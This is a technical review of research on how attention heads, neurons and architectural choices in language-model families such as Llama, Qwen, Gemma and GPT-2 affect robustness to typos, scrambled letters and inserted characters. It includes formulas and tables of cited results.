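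They then subtracted the vectors for the recovered words from the internal states. Accuracy dropped substantially when they did this from an early layer onwards, but much less when they started later. This suggests that the model depends on the rebuilt words mostly before the later layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, only about a quarter of the words were recoverable in the early layers, but removing those still reduced accuracy a lot.

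Blocking attention between characters of the same word had a similar effect. It lowered accuracy most when it began in the early layers, and blocking this attention in only the first five layers lowered the recovery score. In one example, the researchers entered a question about the capital of France one character at a time, and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 99.98%. When they blocked attention among the letters of "France" alone, "Paris" fell to 18%, with "Rome" at 17% and "Berlin" at 12%. The model still favored capital cities, but it no longer clearly identified the country as France.

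### Scrambled letters

In these experiments, the pieces of each word still contained the right letters in the right order. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, scrambled the letters themselves, mainly in tests of Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. They measured how well a model recovers a word's meaning with a score called SemRecScore:

$$\text{SemRecScore}^{(L)} = \frac{x_o^{(L)} \cdot x_s^{(L)}}{\lVert x_o^{(L)} \rVert \, \lVert x_s^{(L)} \rVert}$$

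Here *x*<sub>o</sub> is the model's state at the original word in layer *L*, and *x*<sub>s</sub> is its state at the last piece of the scrambled word. This is the same comparison as canonicity, but made at every layer. The model's predictions for what comes next were usually more similar when the final-layer score was higher, so the score reflects the model's behaviour.

Wang and colleagues varied a word's letters and its context separately. They took 7,556 passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, each with a target word of at least ten letters that the tokenizer keeps whole. They scrambled 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the letters between the word's first and last. At 50%, "relationship" became "relatinioshp". They also kept the same range of percentages of the surrounding words and replaced the rest with underscores.

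The letters mattered far more than the context for recovering a scrambled word. The models recovered the word almost completely by the last layer when a quarter of its inner letters were scrambled, but the final score was only about 0.5 when all of them were. Removing context made almost no difference at any level of scrambling, apart from a slight drop when none remained. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models.

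However, the experiment probably understates the role of context. The words after a scrambled word can't affect the model's state at that word, but they could help later, when the model answers a question about the passage. The target words were also long, and long words are rarely anagrams of other words. A reader can recognize "relatinioshp" with little help from the rest of the sentence, but needs context to tell whether "from" is a scrambled "form".

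*Typoglycemia under the Hood* measures how common such ambiguity is in English. In the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts, only 1,372 of about 1.09 million distinct words become indistinguishable from another word if you ignore the order of their inner letters. If you ignore the order of all the letters, the number rises to 13,904, or 1.3%.

These counts understate how often ambiguity occurs in running text, because some of the words are very common. The 1,372 words appear about 2.5 million times in a corpus of roughly 100 million words, an average of 1,828 times each. The 13,904 words appear about 36 million times, over a third of the corpus. They include "how" and "who", which contain the same letters.

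Context usually shows which word is meant. In the paper's test, with each ambiguous word hidden, BERT scored the correct candidate above the others 96.6% of the time when the candidates shared their inner letters and 97.0% when they shared only the full set of letters. The rest of each sentence was clean, so the task was easier than reading fully scrambled text. Always choosing the more common candidate would probably do well too.

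Scrambled English usually contains enough information to recover the original. But this is true for every model, so it can't explain Qwen3-32B's lead over Llama-3.1-70B on the shuffled maths problems.

### Finding the heads responsible

Wang and colleagues also looked for the heads that process scrambled words. For each head, they summed the attention from a word's last token to all of the word's tokens, including itself. The totals rose with the amount of scrambling. This is weak evidence that the heads do more processing, because an intact word is a single token and a scrambled one is several. The total therefore covers more positions and might rise even if the heads behaved no differently.

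In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, heads 2 and 3 in the first layer attended strongly to the word's pieces only when the word was scrambled. Wang and colleagues didn't remove any heads, so this doesn't show that the model needs them.

A small, informal experiment suggests that Llama-3.2-1B needs at least one particular attention head to recover misspelled words. Asked what "comptuer" means, the model explains that it is a computer. With head 3 in the first layer (L0H3) switched off, it answers that the word means "to be a part of something". Switching off L0H3 had no noticeable effect on text without typos. No other head mattered nearly as much when the model had to correct isolated misspelled words.

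This test has considerable limits. The misspellings in the isolated words all swapped the first two letters, and the words had no context that other heads could have used. Other heads may also take over when one is missing, which would hide the missing head's importance.

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* describes a more systematic search across ten Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The models had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". The researchers used three versions of each definition: a clean one, one with a typo, and a correctly spelled one split into as many tokens as the typo version. The third version separates the effect of the typo from that of having more tokens.

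For each head *h*, they measured how strongly its attention concentrates on a few tokens, written *s*, and compared the versions:

$$\Delta_h = s_h^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_h^{\text{clean}},\, s_h^{\text{split}}\right)$$

They called the 1.5% of heads with the largest values, positive or negative, typo heads. The most extreme values were negative, meaning that these heads spread their attention more widely when there was a typo. They then switched off the typo heads and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. The table shows accuracy on definitions with one typo.

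| Model | All heads | Without random heads | Without typo heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 80% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 76% | 81% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95% | 33% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90% | 10% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 8% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 92% | 88% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 53% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 95% | 9% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 96% | 16% | 15% |

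Losing the typo heads did clearly more damage than losing random heads in the two smaller Qwen models and somewhat more in the smallest Gemma. In the two larger Gemma models, losing random heads did more damage. The Llama models and the two larger Qwen models mostly stopped working either way, so their results provide little evidence about typos. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and a different random choice of heads could have given quite different results.

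Even in Qwen2.5 3B, there is no good evidence that any heads specialise in typos. Without its typo heads, the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 41% on definitions with a typo and from 100% to 46% on clean ones, a relative drop of about 55% in both cases.

The results for neurons are more consistent. A neuron here is a single value inside a feed-forward block, and typo neurons are the 0.5% that respond most specifically to typos. In all ten models, removing typo neurons lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions more than removing random neurons did. Typo neurons are also useful for ordinary text. Removing them lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 94% to 80% with typos and from 100% to 83% without typos.

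The location of these neurons differs between families. With one typo, they are common in the early layers of Gemma 2, especially its two larger models, and in the late layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. With 16 typos, Gemma had more of them in its late layers, so their location can also shift within a model. The paper suggests that the difference between families may come from training methods or data, but does not establish the cause.

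A neuron or head that responds to typos doesn't necessarily help fix them, and the method can't show which ones do. In the two larger Gemma models, the early layers contained more typo neurons when the model got the answer wrong.

### Heads that copy

Chan and colleagues started from what a head does on clean input. Besides the previous-token and induction scores, they gave each of GPT-2's 144 heads a duplicate score, for attending to an earlier occurrence of the same token, and a copying score, for promoting whatever token it attends to. To compute the copying score, they passed a token's vector through the head and scored the result against the whole vocabulary:

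$$c_i = E_i \, W_v^{(h)} W_o^{(h)} U$$

Here *E*<sub>i</sub> is the vector for token *i*, *W*<sub>v</sub> and *W*<sub>o</sub> are the head's value and output matrices, and *U* turns a vector into one score per vocabulary entry. The copying score is the share of 5,000 randomly chosen tokens whose own entry is among the five with the highest scores.

Chan and colleagues then corrupted the text at a rate of 30%, either by replacing tokens at random or by shuffling a stretch of them. They patched in each head's output from the clean run, one head at a time, and measured how much of the damage this undid:

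$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{NLL}_{\text{corrupted}} - \text{NLL}_{\text{patched}}}{\text{NLL}_{\text{corrupted}} - \text{NLL}_{\text{clean}}} \times 100\%$$

For example, replacing tokens raised GPT-2's NLL from 3.917 to 8.569. If patching one head lowered it to 8.104, recovery would be 10%.

The table shows how each score correlates with recovery and with how much a head's attention spreads out under corruption.

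| Score | Spreading, tokens replaced | Recovery, tokens replaced | Spreading, tokens shuffled | Recovery, tokens shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −0.467 | 0.147 | −0.670 | −0.011 |
| Duplicate | 0.218 | 0.163 | 0.559 | 0.247 |
| Induction | 0.571 | −0.153 | 0.609 | −0.017 |
| Copying | 0.134 | 0.736 | 0.248 | 0.603 |

Only the copying score correlates strongly with recovery, but it has little to do with changes in attention. The reverse holds for induction heads, whose score is related to changes in attention but not strongly to recovery. So the heads whose attention changes most under corruption aren't necessarily the ones worth restoring. This may help explain why typo heads, which the researchers selected by changes in attention, were often no more important than randomly chosen heads.

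Copying heads might appear important only because they are concentrated in layers where any head has a large effect, or because they have larger matrices, so that restoring their output changes more. To check, Chan and colleagues averaged the results for each head and controlled for its layer and the size of its matrices. The correlation fell only from 0.755 to 0.733 for replaced tokens, and from 0.640 to 0.505 for shuffled ones.

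They still don't claim that copying causes the recovery. Patching restores everything a head does, so it can't show which part helped, and heads with high copying scores may be more influential in general. A direct test would have to change how much a head copies without changing the rest of its behaviour.

The results are also weak evidence about how models read misspelled words. Patching requires the clean and corrupted texts to have the same number of tokens, so Chan and colleagues patched heads only for corruptions that replace or shuffle whole tokens. These corruptions don't split a word into pieces that the model has to reassemble.

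### From one model to another

Busigin and Pinter found attention heads that rebuild corrupted words in every model family they tested, so finding these heads in a robust model doesn't show that its attention design makes it more robust than other families. How well a model rebuilds words doesn't predict its robustness across families either. The table shows Yang and colleagues' results on an easy set of science questions split into single characters. The recovery score is the highest that each model reached in any layer.

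| Model | Normal accuracy | Points lost with single characters | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 3.5 | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 2.3 | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 35.8 | 69.9% |

Qwen recovered the fewest words and lost the least accuracy. Model size alone doesn't explain Llama's large loss, because Qwen2.5-3B lost only 6.7 points. Mistral-7B v0.1 recovered words about as well as Qwen2.5-7B but lost 58.4 points. Within a family, models that recovered more words in their early layers were more robust, but they were also larger. The recovery scores may not be fully comparable between families, because each depends on the model's own lookup table.

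A more informative experiment would compare heads in two models of similar size, such as Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers could give both models the same words with shuffled letters, one character per token. This would remove most of the difference between the tokenizers and keep the clean and corrupted texts the same length, as patching requires. In each model, they would find the heads that gather the letters and replace their outputs on the corrupted text with their outputs on the clean text. If the gap in accuracy between the models closed, the less robust model's weakness would probably lie in these heads' outputs. If both models improved but the gap stayed the same, its cause would more likely be elsewhere, perhaps in the feed-forward blocks.

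None of these studies compares how well attention heads in different model families rebuild corrupted words. Busigin and Pinter cover the most families, but they use correctly spelled words. Yang and colleagues block attention in all heads at once, and Chan and colleagues analyse heads only in GPT-2. The search for typo heads covers three families, but its results are too erratic to support a comparison. Even if a few heads accounted for the whole robustness gap between two families, the cause could be what those heads learned in training rather than the attention design.

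## Whether the design of attention predicts robustness

The Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral checkpoints compared so far all use the same basic attention formula. They can differ in which positions a head can attend to, how many heads share keys and values, and how the model encodes position. Any of these differences could affect how a model handles damaged text. Some researchers have changed the formula or replaced attention entirely, and their experiments test whether much larger design changes affect robustness.

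### When a sliding window can matter

A model enforces limits on reading with a mask. For every pair of positions, the mask contains a number that the model adds to the score *q·k*/√*d* before converting the scores into shares. Adding 0 changes nothing, and adding −∞ makes the share zero. If positions count from 1 and the window covers *w* tokens including the current one, the ordinary causal mask and the sliding-window mask are

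$$M^{\text{causal}}_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad M^{\text{window}}_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i - w < j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Let *N* be the total number of tokens, including the instructions, the problem and whatever the model has written so far. If *N* is at most *w*, then *i* − *w* is at most 0 for every position *i*. Every position *j* is at least 1, so *i* − *w* < *j* always holds. The only condition left is *j* ≤ *i*, which makes the two masks identical. With the same weights, the model would give the same output with or without the window.

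When a text of *N* tokens is longer than the window of *w* tokens, the sliding-window mask blocks (*N* − *w*)(*N* − *w* + 1)/2 pairs of positions that a causal mask would allow. With a text of 1,200 tokens and a window of 1,024, that is 15,576 pairs, or about 2% of the total.

Mistral-7B v0.1 and Gemma-2-9B have windows of 4,096 tokens, the larger Gemma 3 models have windows of 1,024, and ZGCM-1 has windows of 128.

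A grade-school maths problem usually has a few hundred characters. Suppose one has 300, and someone inserts *k* invisible characters after each of them. If the tokenizer uses one token for each original character and *b* for each invisible one, the problem has 300 × (1 + *kb*) tokens. The value of *b* is 1 if the invisible character has its own token, and up to 4 if the tokenizer splits it into bytes. The clean figure below assumes four characters per token.

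| Version of the problem | Tokens if *b* = 1 | Tokens if *b* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75 | 75 |
| Clean, one character per token | 300 | 300 |
| One invisible character after each original one | 600 | 1,500 |
| Two | 900 | 2,700 |
| Three | 1,200 | 3,900 |

A window of 4,096 tokens affects none of these versions, although the longest leaves only 196 tokens for the instructions and the answer. Gemma 3's window would matter with three invisible characters per original character, or with one if the tokenizer splits each invisible character into four bytes. ZGCM-1's window would affect every version except the clean problem in its normal tokens.

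Long prompts and answers can also make the text exceed the window. Zhao and colleagues put three worked examples before each question, and a model that reasons at length may write thousands of tokens. The window may then restrict the model on clean text too, so it doesn't necessarily explain any extra loss from corruption.

Even a window that blocks some positions rarely separates the letters of one word. With three invisible characters after each letter and four tokens for each invisible character, neighbouring letters are 13 tokens apart. The five letters of "world" then span 53 tokens, so attention heads could still gather them within a 128-token window. The window could stop a layer from reading the start of the problem, but layers without a window can still read it, and information from further back can also arrive in several steps, one window per layer.

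On short texts, an attention window could affect how well a model reads damaged words only through its effect on training. Training documents are often longer than the window, and a layer that can't use distant text may become better at combining nearby tokens, which would help the model read fragments. But having a window isn't enough to make a model robust. In Yang and colleagues' tests on short science questions, single-character tokens lowered Gemma-2-9B's score by 3.5 points and Mistral-7B v0.1's by 58.4 points, although both models have windows of 4,096 tokens.

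A better test would train otherwise identical models with different proportions of windowed layers and then give them corrupted text. Google trained such models when it developed Gemma 3, and found that changing the ratio of windowed to global layers made little difference to perplexity, a measure of prediction derived from NLL. But it reported only perplexity on ordinary text, and two models that predict clean text equally well can still differ in how much typos affect them.

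### Shared keys and values

In grouped-query attention, two heads that share keys and values can still attend to different positions because each computes its own queries. But if they attend to the same position, both receive the same value vector.

Sharing values between attention heads could make models less robust to damaged words. Busigin and Pinter traced how Llama 2 7B joins two halves of a word and found that the effect of the important heads came almost entirely from the values they carried. A layer with fewer sets of values has fewer separate ways to represent each fragment. If that is a bottleneck, models with more sharing should be less robust when corruption splits words into many pieces.

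Qwen2.5 shares keys and values across query heads and GPT-2 doesn't, so the bottleneck explanation predicts that character noise should hurt Qwen2.5 more. The results of Chan and colleagues only partly fit this prediction, because heavy character noise raised NLL more for Qwen2.5 but changed GPT-2's written output slightly more. The two families also differ in tokenizer, size and training history. Grouped-query attention, rotary encoding and vocabulary size all remain untested explanations.

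Whether a model has grouped-query attention and rotary encoding is a poor predictor of how well it reads fragments. Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B v0.1 and Qwen2.5-7B all have both features, but Qwen2.5-7B lost only 2.3 points with single-character tokens in the same experiment. The amount of key-value sharing could still matter, but this is hard to check with released models. In the first Gemma generation, for example, the 2B model shares more than the 7B model but is also much smaller.

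### Position encoding

Rotary encoding rotates a query or key one pair of numbers at a time. At position *i*, pair *m* turns by *i* times

$$\theta_m = \text{base}^{-2m/d}$$

where *d* is the length of the vector and *m* starts at 0. If *R*<sub>i</sub> stands for all the rotations at position *i*, the score between a query at *i* and a key at *j* is

$$(R_i q) \cdot (R_j k) = q \cdot (R_{j-i}\, k)$$

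The two rotations partly cancel, so only the distance between the tokens matters. GPT-2 instead learns a vector for each absolute position and adds it to the token's own vector.

The difference could matter when corruption changes the number of tokens. Suppose a typo near the start of a text adds two tokens, which moves two later words from positions 20 and 25 to 22 and 27. The distance between them is still 5, so a rotary model's position encoding has the same effect on the attention between them, whereas GPT-2 gives both words new position vectors. Rotary models should then have an advantage when corruption splits words into more tokens.

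Chan and colleagues' results don't show this pattern. Qwen2.5's most consistent advantage over GPT-2 was with shuffled tokens, where the number of tokens stays the same, rather than with character noise or typos, where it changes. The results provide no clear support for a benefit from rotary encoding, but they don't rule one out, because the families differ in many other ways.

Zhuo and colleagues explain the results for shuffled letters by saying that rotary encoding keeps neighbouring characters close together. If each letter of a five-letter word is a token, shuffling can move a letter by at most four positions under any position encoding. Rotary encoding can therefore help only if it leads the model to treat small changes in distance as unimportant.

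The formula for rotary position embeddings doesn't guarantee robustness to small shifts in position. The fastest pair of dimensions turns by 1 radian, or 57 degrees, with every token, so moving a token by one position changes that pair's contribution to the attention score a lot. A head can use this to distinguish one neighbour from the next, but whether it attends strictly to the previous token or to any token nearby depends on what it learns.

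Inserted characters push the letters of a word further apart, so a head that has learned to attend to the previous token would attend to an invisible character instead of a letter. Position might therefore explain more of the damage from inserted characters, but distance alone can't explain most of the damage when those characters vary. Qwen3-30B did far better when all the inserted characters were the same than when they varied, although the letters were probably about equally far apart in both cases.

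Models also differ in their rotary base, which Mistral raised from 10,000 to 1,000,000 between versions 0.1 and 0.2. With vectors of 128 numbers, this change doesn't affect the fastest-turning pair, but it makes pair 32, in the middle, turn ten times more slowly. Even with the lower base, pair 32 turns by less than 3 degrees over five tokens. The pairs between these two slow down by smaller factors, which could affect how the model reads nearby letters, but the larger base probably matters mainly for long texts.

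Comparing the two Mistral versions can't settle the question, because version 0.2 also dropped the sliding window. If version 0.2 were more robust on long inputs, either change could be responsible.

### Subtracting one attention map from another

If windows, grouping and position encoding are too subtle to matter, a change to the attention formula itself might have a clearer effect. *Differential Transformer* (2024) describes a model in which each head computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts one from the other:

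$$\text{DiffAttn}(X) = \left(\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_1 K_1^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) - \lambda\, \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_2 K_2^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\right)V$$

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* contain the queries, keys and values for the whole text, and the softmax function turns scores into shares. The model learns λ, whose initial value is 0.2 in the first layer and close to 0.8 in the last layers. The idea comes from noise-cancelling headphones. If both sets of weights include the same attention to irrelevant text, subtraction should remove much of it.

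Suppose a head reads one letter and three invisible characters. The first set of weights gives the letter 40% and each invisible character 20%, and the second gives the letter 10% and each invisible character 30%. With λ at 0.5, subtracting half of the second set from the first leaves 0.35 for the letter and 0.05 for each invisible character. The letter's share of the total rises from 40% to 70%. This works only if the model has learned to recognise invisible characters as irrelevant. With a typo, there may be nothing to cancel, because the wrong letter is part of the word the model has to read.

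The published tests concern irrelevant text, not damaged text. They compared a differential and a standard model, each with about 3 billion parameters and trained in the same way. The models had to retrieve numbers from sentences that each assigned a number to a city, hidden in texts of about 4,000 tokens. With one such sentence, both models always found the number. With six sentences and questions about two of the cities, the differential model was right 85% of the time and the standard one 55%. When the answer was at the end of the text, it received 40% of the differential model's attention and 9% of the standard model's, while the irrelevant context received 1% and 49%, respectively.

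*Differential Transformer* also reports greater "robustness" in learning from examples. The differential model's accuracy varied much less when the same examples were put in different orders. This is a real advantage, but every word in the examples was intact, and none of the paper's main experiments tests misspelled or scrambled words.

The ablations in *Differential Transformer* measure only negative log-likelihood loss on ordinary text. At 1.4 billion parameters, the standard model's loss was 3.087 and the differential model's was 3.062. Giving the standard model the differential model's smaller number of heads, or its extra normalisation step, changed the loss by at most 0.001. Removing that step from the differential model raised its loss to 3.122, above the standard model's. So differential attention's subtraction improved prediction only in combination with the extra normalisation,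 and these figures don't show what either contributes to robustness.

Researchers also disagree about why subtraction works. *NDT* (2026) proposes that the two sets of weights specialise in different aspects of the text and that a model should combine them constructively instead of subtracting one from the other. If that is right, the benefit may have little to do with removing noise. The paper applies its alternative to sentiment analysis. Differential attention also needs noticeably more computation and memory than standard attention with the same number of parameters, according to *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025).

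### Whether subtraction can make a model more fragile

Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that subtraction can amplify some disturbances. Let *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub> measure how strongly the two sets of weights, *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub>, react to a small change in the input, and let θ be the angle between the directions in which they react. The reaction of the difference is then

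$$g_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{g_1^2 + \lambda^2 g_2^2 - 2\lambda\, g_1 g_2 \cos\theta}$$

If both sets react equally strongly and λ is 0.8, their difference reacts 0.2 times as strongly as the first set alone when they react in the same direction, and 1.8 times as strongly when they react in opposite directions. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training encourages opposite reactions, because the two sets need to differ where the relevant information is.

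One experiment compared small image models with standard or differential attention, trained on the same images. Each attack searched for tiny pixel changes that would alter a model's answer. Among one-layer models, attacks succeeded more often against those with differential attention. The success rate also varied widely with the starting value of λ, from 41% at 0.5 to 85% at 0.8 and 42% at 0.95, while accuracy on clean images stayed around 85–87% for the values tested.

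Adding layers made the differential models more robust than their standard counterparts under the smallest attacks, but both kinds almost always failed under larger ones. Language models have dozens of layers, so the single-layer result is a poor guide to how they would behave.

Takahashi and colleagues explain the reversal with an upper limit on how much a disturbance can grow over *D* layers. The limit is (α*L*<sub>diff</sub>)<sup>*D*</sup> for differential attention and (*L*<sub>standard</sub>)<sup>*D*</sup> for standard attention, where each *L* is the most that a typical layer can amplify a disturbance and α is the fraction left after cancellation. They conclude that the two limits cross at some depth. But this can happen only if α or the *L*s change with depth. Otherwise, whichever limit is lower for one layer is lower for any number of layers. The evidence for the reversal is therefore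 mainly experimental.

These results may not carry over to typos. The formula above applies only to small changes, such as a slight change to a pixel, but a typo replaces one token with another, whose vector may be very different. The experiments also used a search for the most damaging change, whereas typos are accidental.

Chan and colleagues show how much this second difference can matter. They compared random token replacements with HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's own gradients to shortlist 50 harmful replacements at each chosen position and picks the worst. At a rate of 30%, the average NLL under random replacement was 8.39 for the GPT-2 models and 8.74 for the Qwen2.5 models. Under HotFlip, it was 10.48 for GPT-2 and 9.95 for Qwen2.5. The order of the families therefore depended on whether someone was trying to cause damage. (These averages don't adjust for clean scores or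 tokenizers.)

### Attention compared with other designs

Some experiments compare models that have attention with models that don't. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, measured how often a model changes its answer when noise disturbs a single token:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\text{answer changes when token } \tau \text{ is disturbed}]\right]$$

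Here *T* is the number of tokens, and the average is over many texts and random disturbances. A sensitivity of 0.15 means disturbing one token changes the answer 15% of the time.

For language, they compared RoBERTa, a BERT-style transformer, with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads tokens in order and keeps a running summary. Both had the same number of layers and learned from scratch to judge whether two sentences or questions meant the same thing. On the sentence task, sensitivity was 0.15 for the LSTM and 0.002 for RoBERTa. On the question task, it was 0.09 for the LSTM and 0.03 for RoBERTa.

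Vasudeva and colleagues added random noise to the token's vector, with a standard deviation almost four times that of the vector's entries. This is closer to wiping out a word than to misspelling it, and unlike a typo, it doesn't change the number of tokens. They measured sensitivity mainly on the training examples, because they wanted to know what kind of solution each model had learned. Results on new, misspelled text could differ.

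The LSTM was more sensitive to tokens near the end of the text, while RoBERTa was about equally sensitive to tokens in most positions. This is probably because an LSTM's summary can lose early information, whereas attention can access any position directly. When the researchers added weaker noise to every token, the ratio between the models on the question task fell from 3 to about 2. A model can thus be much better at handling one corrupted token than slight noise in every token.

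Image experiments gave a similar ranking. On a standard set of small images, two transformers had sensitivities of 0.005 and 0.001, compared with 0.083 and 0.367 for two convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels. A third convolutional network divided images into patches, as transformers do, but still had a sensitivity of 0.083, so patches alone don't explain the transformers' advantage. On another image set, simple feed-forward networks (MLPs) were also more sensitive than a transformer.

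None of this can explain differences between Llama and Qwen, which are both transformers. Within that design, changing the number of layers or heads in an image transformer left its sensitivity about the same. Replacing the softmax function in RoBERTa's attention with ReLU, which is simpler, lowered sensitivity from 0.002 to 0.001 on the sentence task and from 0.03 to 0.02 on the question task.

The ReLU result is one of the few that isolate part of the attention formula in a language model. Vasudeva and colleagues suggest that softmax makes a model concentrate on a few tokens, so a disturbance to one of them has a larger effect. This explanation is in tension with the case for differential attention, which also concentrates attention on fewer tokens. Such concentration should help when most of a text is irrelevant but could hurt when one of the important tokens is damaged.

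### Models trained on the same bytes

*Going Deeper With Memories* (Khadangi, 2026) has the closest comparison of designs on corrupted spelling. All the models read raw bytes, so differences between subword tokenizers can't affect the results. They each have about 100 million parameters and were trained on the same text for the same number of steps, with three runs per model.

One model is a standard transformer. Another, FastWeight, replaces attention with a memory matrix *M* that it updates at every byte:

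$$M_t = \gamma_t M_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = M_t^\top q_t$$

It adds each new key and value to the memory, scales older content down by a factor γ, and uses the query to read the result. The memory stays the same size however long the text is. State-space models such as Mamba also carry a fixed-size state through the text but update it differently, so they may not respond to corruption in the same way.

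DeepMem, the paper's new design, shortens the text in steps using FastWeight blocks and restores it to full length using attention. It also keeps an exact copy of the original bytes. The other two models, a small version of BLT and AU-Net, use attention but also shorten the text internally.

Khadangi tested the models on HellaSwag with deleted characters, repeated characters, spaced-out letters, capital letters and random case. The paper reports average scores of 29.00% for DeepMem, 28.87% for FastWeight and 27.73% for the transformer. These averages include the score on clean text, so they don't measure robustness alone. The next table separates the clean score from the scores on altered text. Its last column shows how much of each model's score above 25%, the level expected from guessing, was lost.

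| Model | Clean | Average of the corrupted versions | Points lost | Share of score above chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 28.81% | 27.51% | 1.30 | 34% |
| FastWeight | 29.95% | 28.65% | 1.30 | 26% |
| DeepMem | 30.30% | 28.73% | 1.57 | 30% |
| BLT | 28.80% | 27.80% | 1.00 | 26% |
| AU-Net | 28.64% | 27.70% | 0.94 | 26% |

Replacing attention with FastWeight raised accuracy by 1.14 points on both clean and corrupted text, so the model lost as many points to corruption as before. DeepMem had the highest score on corrupted text but also lost the most points to corruption.

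The transformer did worst relative to chance, but its clean score was only 3.81 points above guessing, and individual scores varied by about 0.4 points between runs. These models are too weak at HellaSwag to show whether one design is more robust than another.

Khadangi also took a version of DeepMem and replaced its FastWeight blocks with attention. The average score fell by 1.43 points, and Khadangi concludes that the memory blocks remain important for robustness. But the version with attention scored 1.17 points lower even on clean text, compared with 1.48 points lower on corrupted text. Only about 0.3 points could therefore reflect an extra effect of corruption, and each version was trained only once.

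### How much training can change without changing the design

Training can make the same design more or less sensitive. When Vasudeva and colleagues trained an image transformer to give the same answer with and without added noise, it became less sensitive and more robust to several other kinds of corruption. A design may tend towards robustness from the start, and further training can strengthen that tendency.

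Tao and colleagues attribute robustness to the training objective rather than the architecture. They compared models of very different designs and found that accuracy declined along nearly the same curve when the noise affected whole words. The curves diverged under character noise, which they trace to how typos change the tokens.

They then tested eight encoders, models that turn a text into a vector, trained in six different ways. At first, the encoders responded to noise very differently. After brief contrastive training, which teaches a model to give related texts similar vectors and unrelated texts different ones, their responses all followed a common curve.

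This is good evidence that training can outweigh any initial differences between the encoders. It is weaker evidence that training caused those differences, since a strong enough new objective might also hide the effects of architecture. Contrastive training rewards a model fairly directly for keeping similar texts together, so it may be unusually good at producing the same response to noise.

Llama and Qwen were both pretrained to predict the next token. If training explains the gap in robustness between them, the cause is therefore more likely to be the content or amount of their pretraining text, or their later training to follow instructions and reason.

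## How damage spreads through the layers of different families

A typo first affects a few tokens, and by the last layer its effect may have changed the answer or nearly disappeared. Researchers track this effect by comparing a model's internal states layer by layer and by activation patching. Using both methods, they have found large differences between families, which some researchers attribute to architecture.

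### Comparing states layer by layer

Labiosa and colleagues use a measure called layer-wise divergence. For each layer *L*, they average the model's states over all positions in the clean text, do the same for the corrupted text, and compare the two averages:

$$\text{LRD}(L) = 1 - \cos\left(\bar{h}^{(L)}_{\text{clean}},\, \bar{h}^{(L)}_{\text{corrupted}}\right)$$

The result is 0 if the averages point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Averaging makes it possible to compare texts with different numbers of tokens, but it also hides where in the text the difference lies. Attention can carry the effect of a typo from one position to many later ones, so divergence may grow with depth even if no single position gets worse.

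The divergence between a model's clean and corrupted states is also not a measure of harm. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) corrupted questions for five models from the Gemma, OLMo, Llama and Qwen families and compared the clean and corrupted states at the last position of each prompt. With mild corruptions such as shuffled letters, the two states were often about as close when the model failed as when it answered correctly.

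Divergence is also hard to compare between models. Suppose a model's clean state is (10, 1) and its corrupted state is (10, −1). The second number has reversed, but the divergence is only 0.02. In a model whose first number is 1 instead of 10, the same reversal gives a divergence of 1. To reduce this problem, Chan and colleagues remove the five most variable dimensions before comparing states with a related measure. The formula above includes every dimension.

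### Two patterns

Labiosa and colleagues applied six kinds of corruption to grade-school maths problems: typos, OCR noise, changes to spacing, changes to case, errors like those of speech recognition, and homophone swaps such as "their" for "there". They then sorted five models by how divergence changed with depth.

They call the pattern spike-and-suppress when divergence is large in the early layers and then shrinks, as in Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, and late accumulation when it starts small and grows, as in the other three. They summarise the difference with a recovery rate, the fraction of the initial divergence that has disappeared by the final layer:

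$$R = \frac{\text{LRD}(0) - \text{LRD}(L_{\max})}{\text{LRD}(0)}$$

| Model | Trend with depth | Recovery, homophones | Recovery, other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | flat or falling | 56.5% | 34.5–60.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | flat or falling | 51.5% | 21.0–38.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | rising | 34.5% | 0–3.5% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | rising | 38.0% | 0–4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | rising | 39.8% | 0–5.2% |

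These percentages may not measure quite what the formula defines. The formula gives a negative number whenever divergence ends higher than it started, but none of the reported values is negative, even for the three models in which divergence grows. The values are also all multiples of 0.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and of 0.5% for the other models, as they would be if they were counts of problems out of 500 and 200, respectively.

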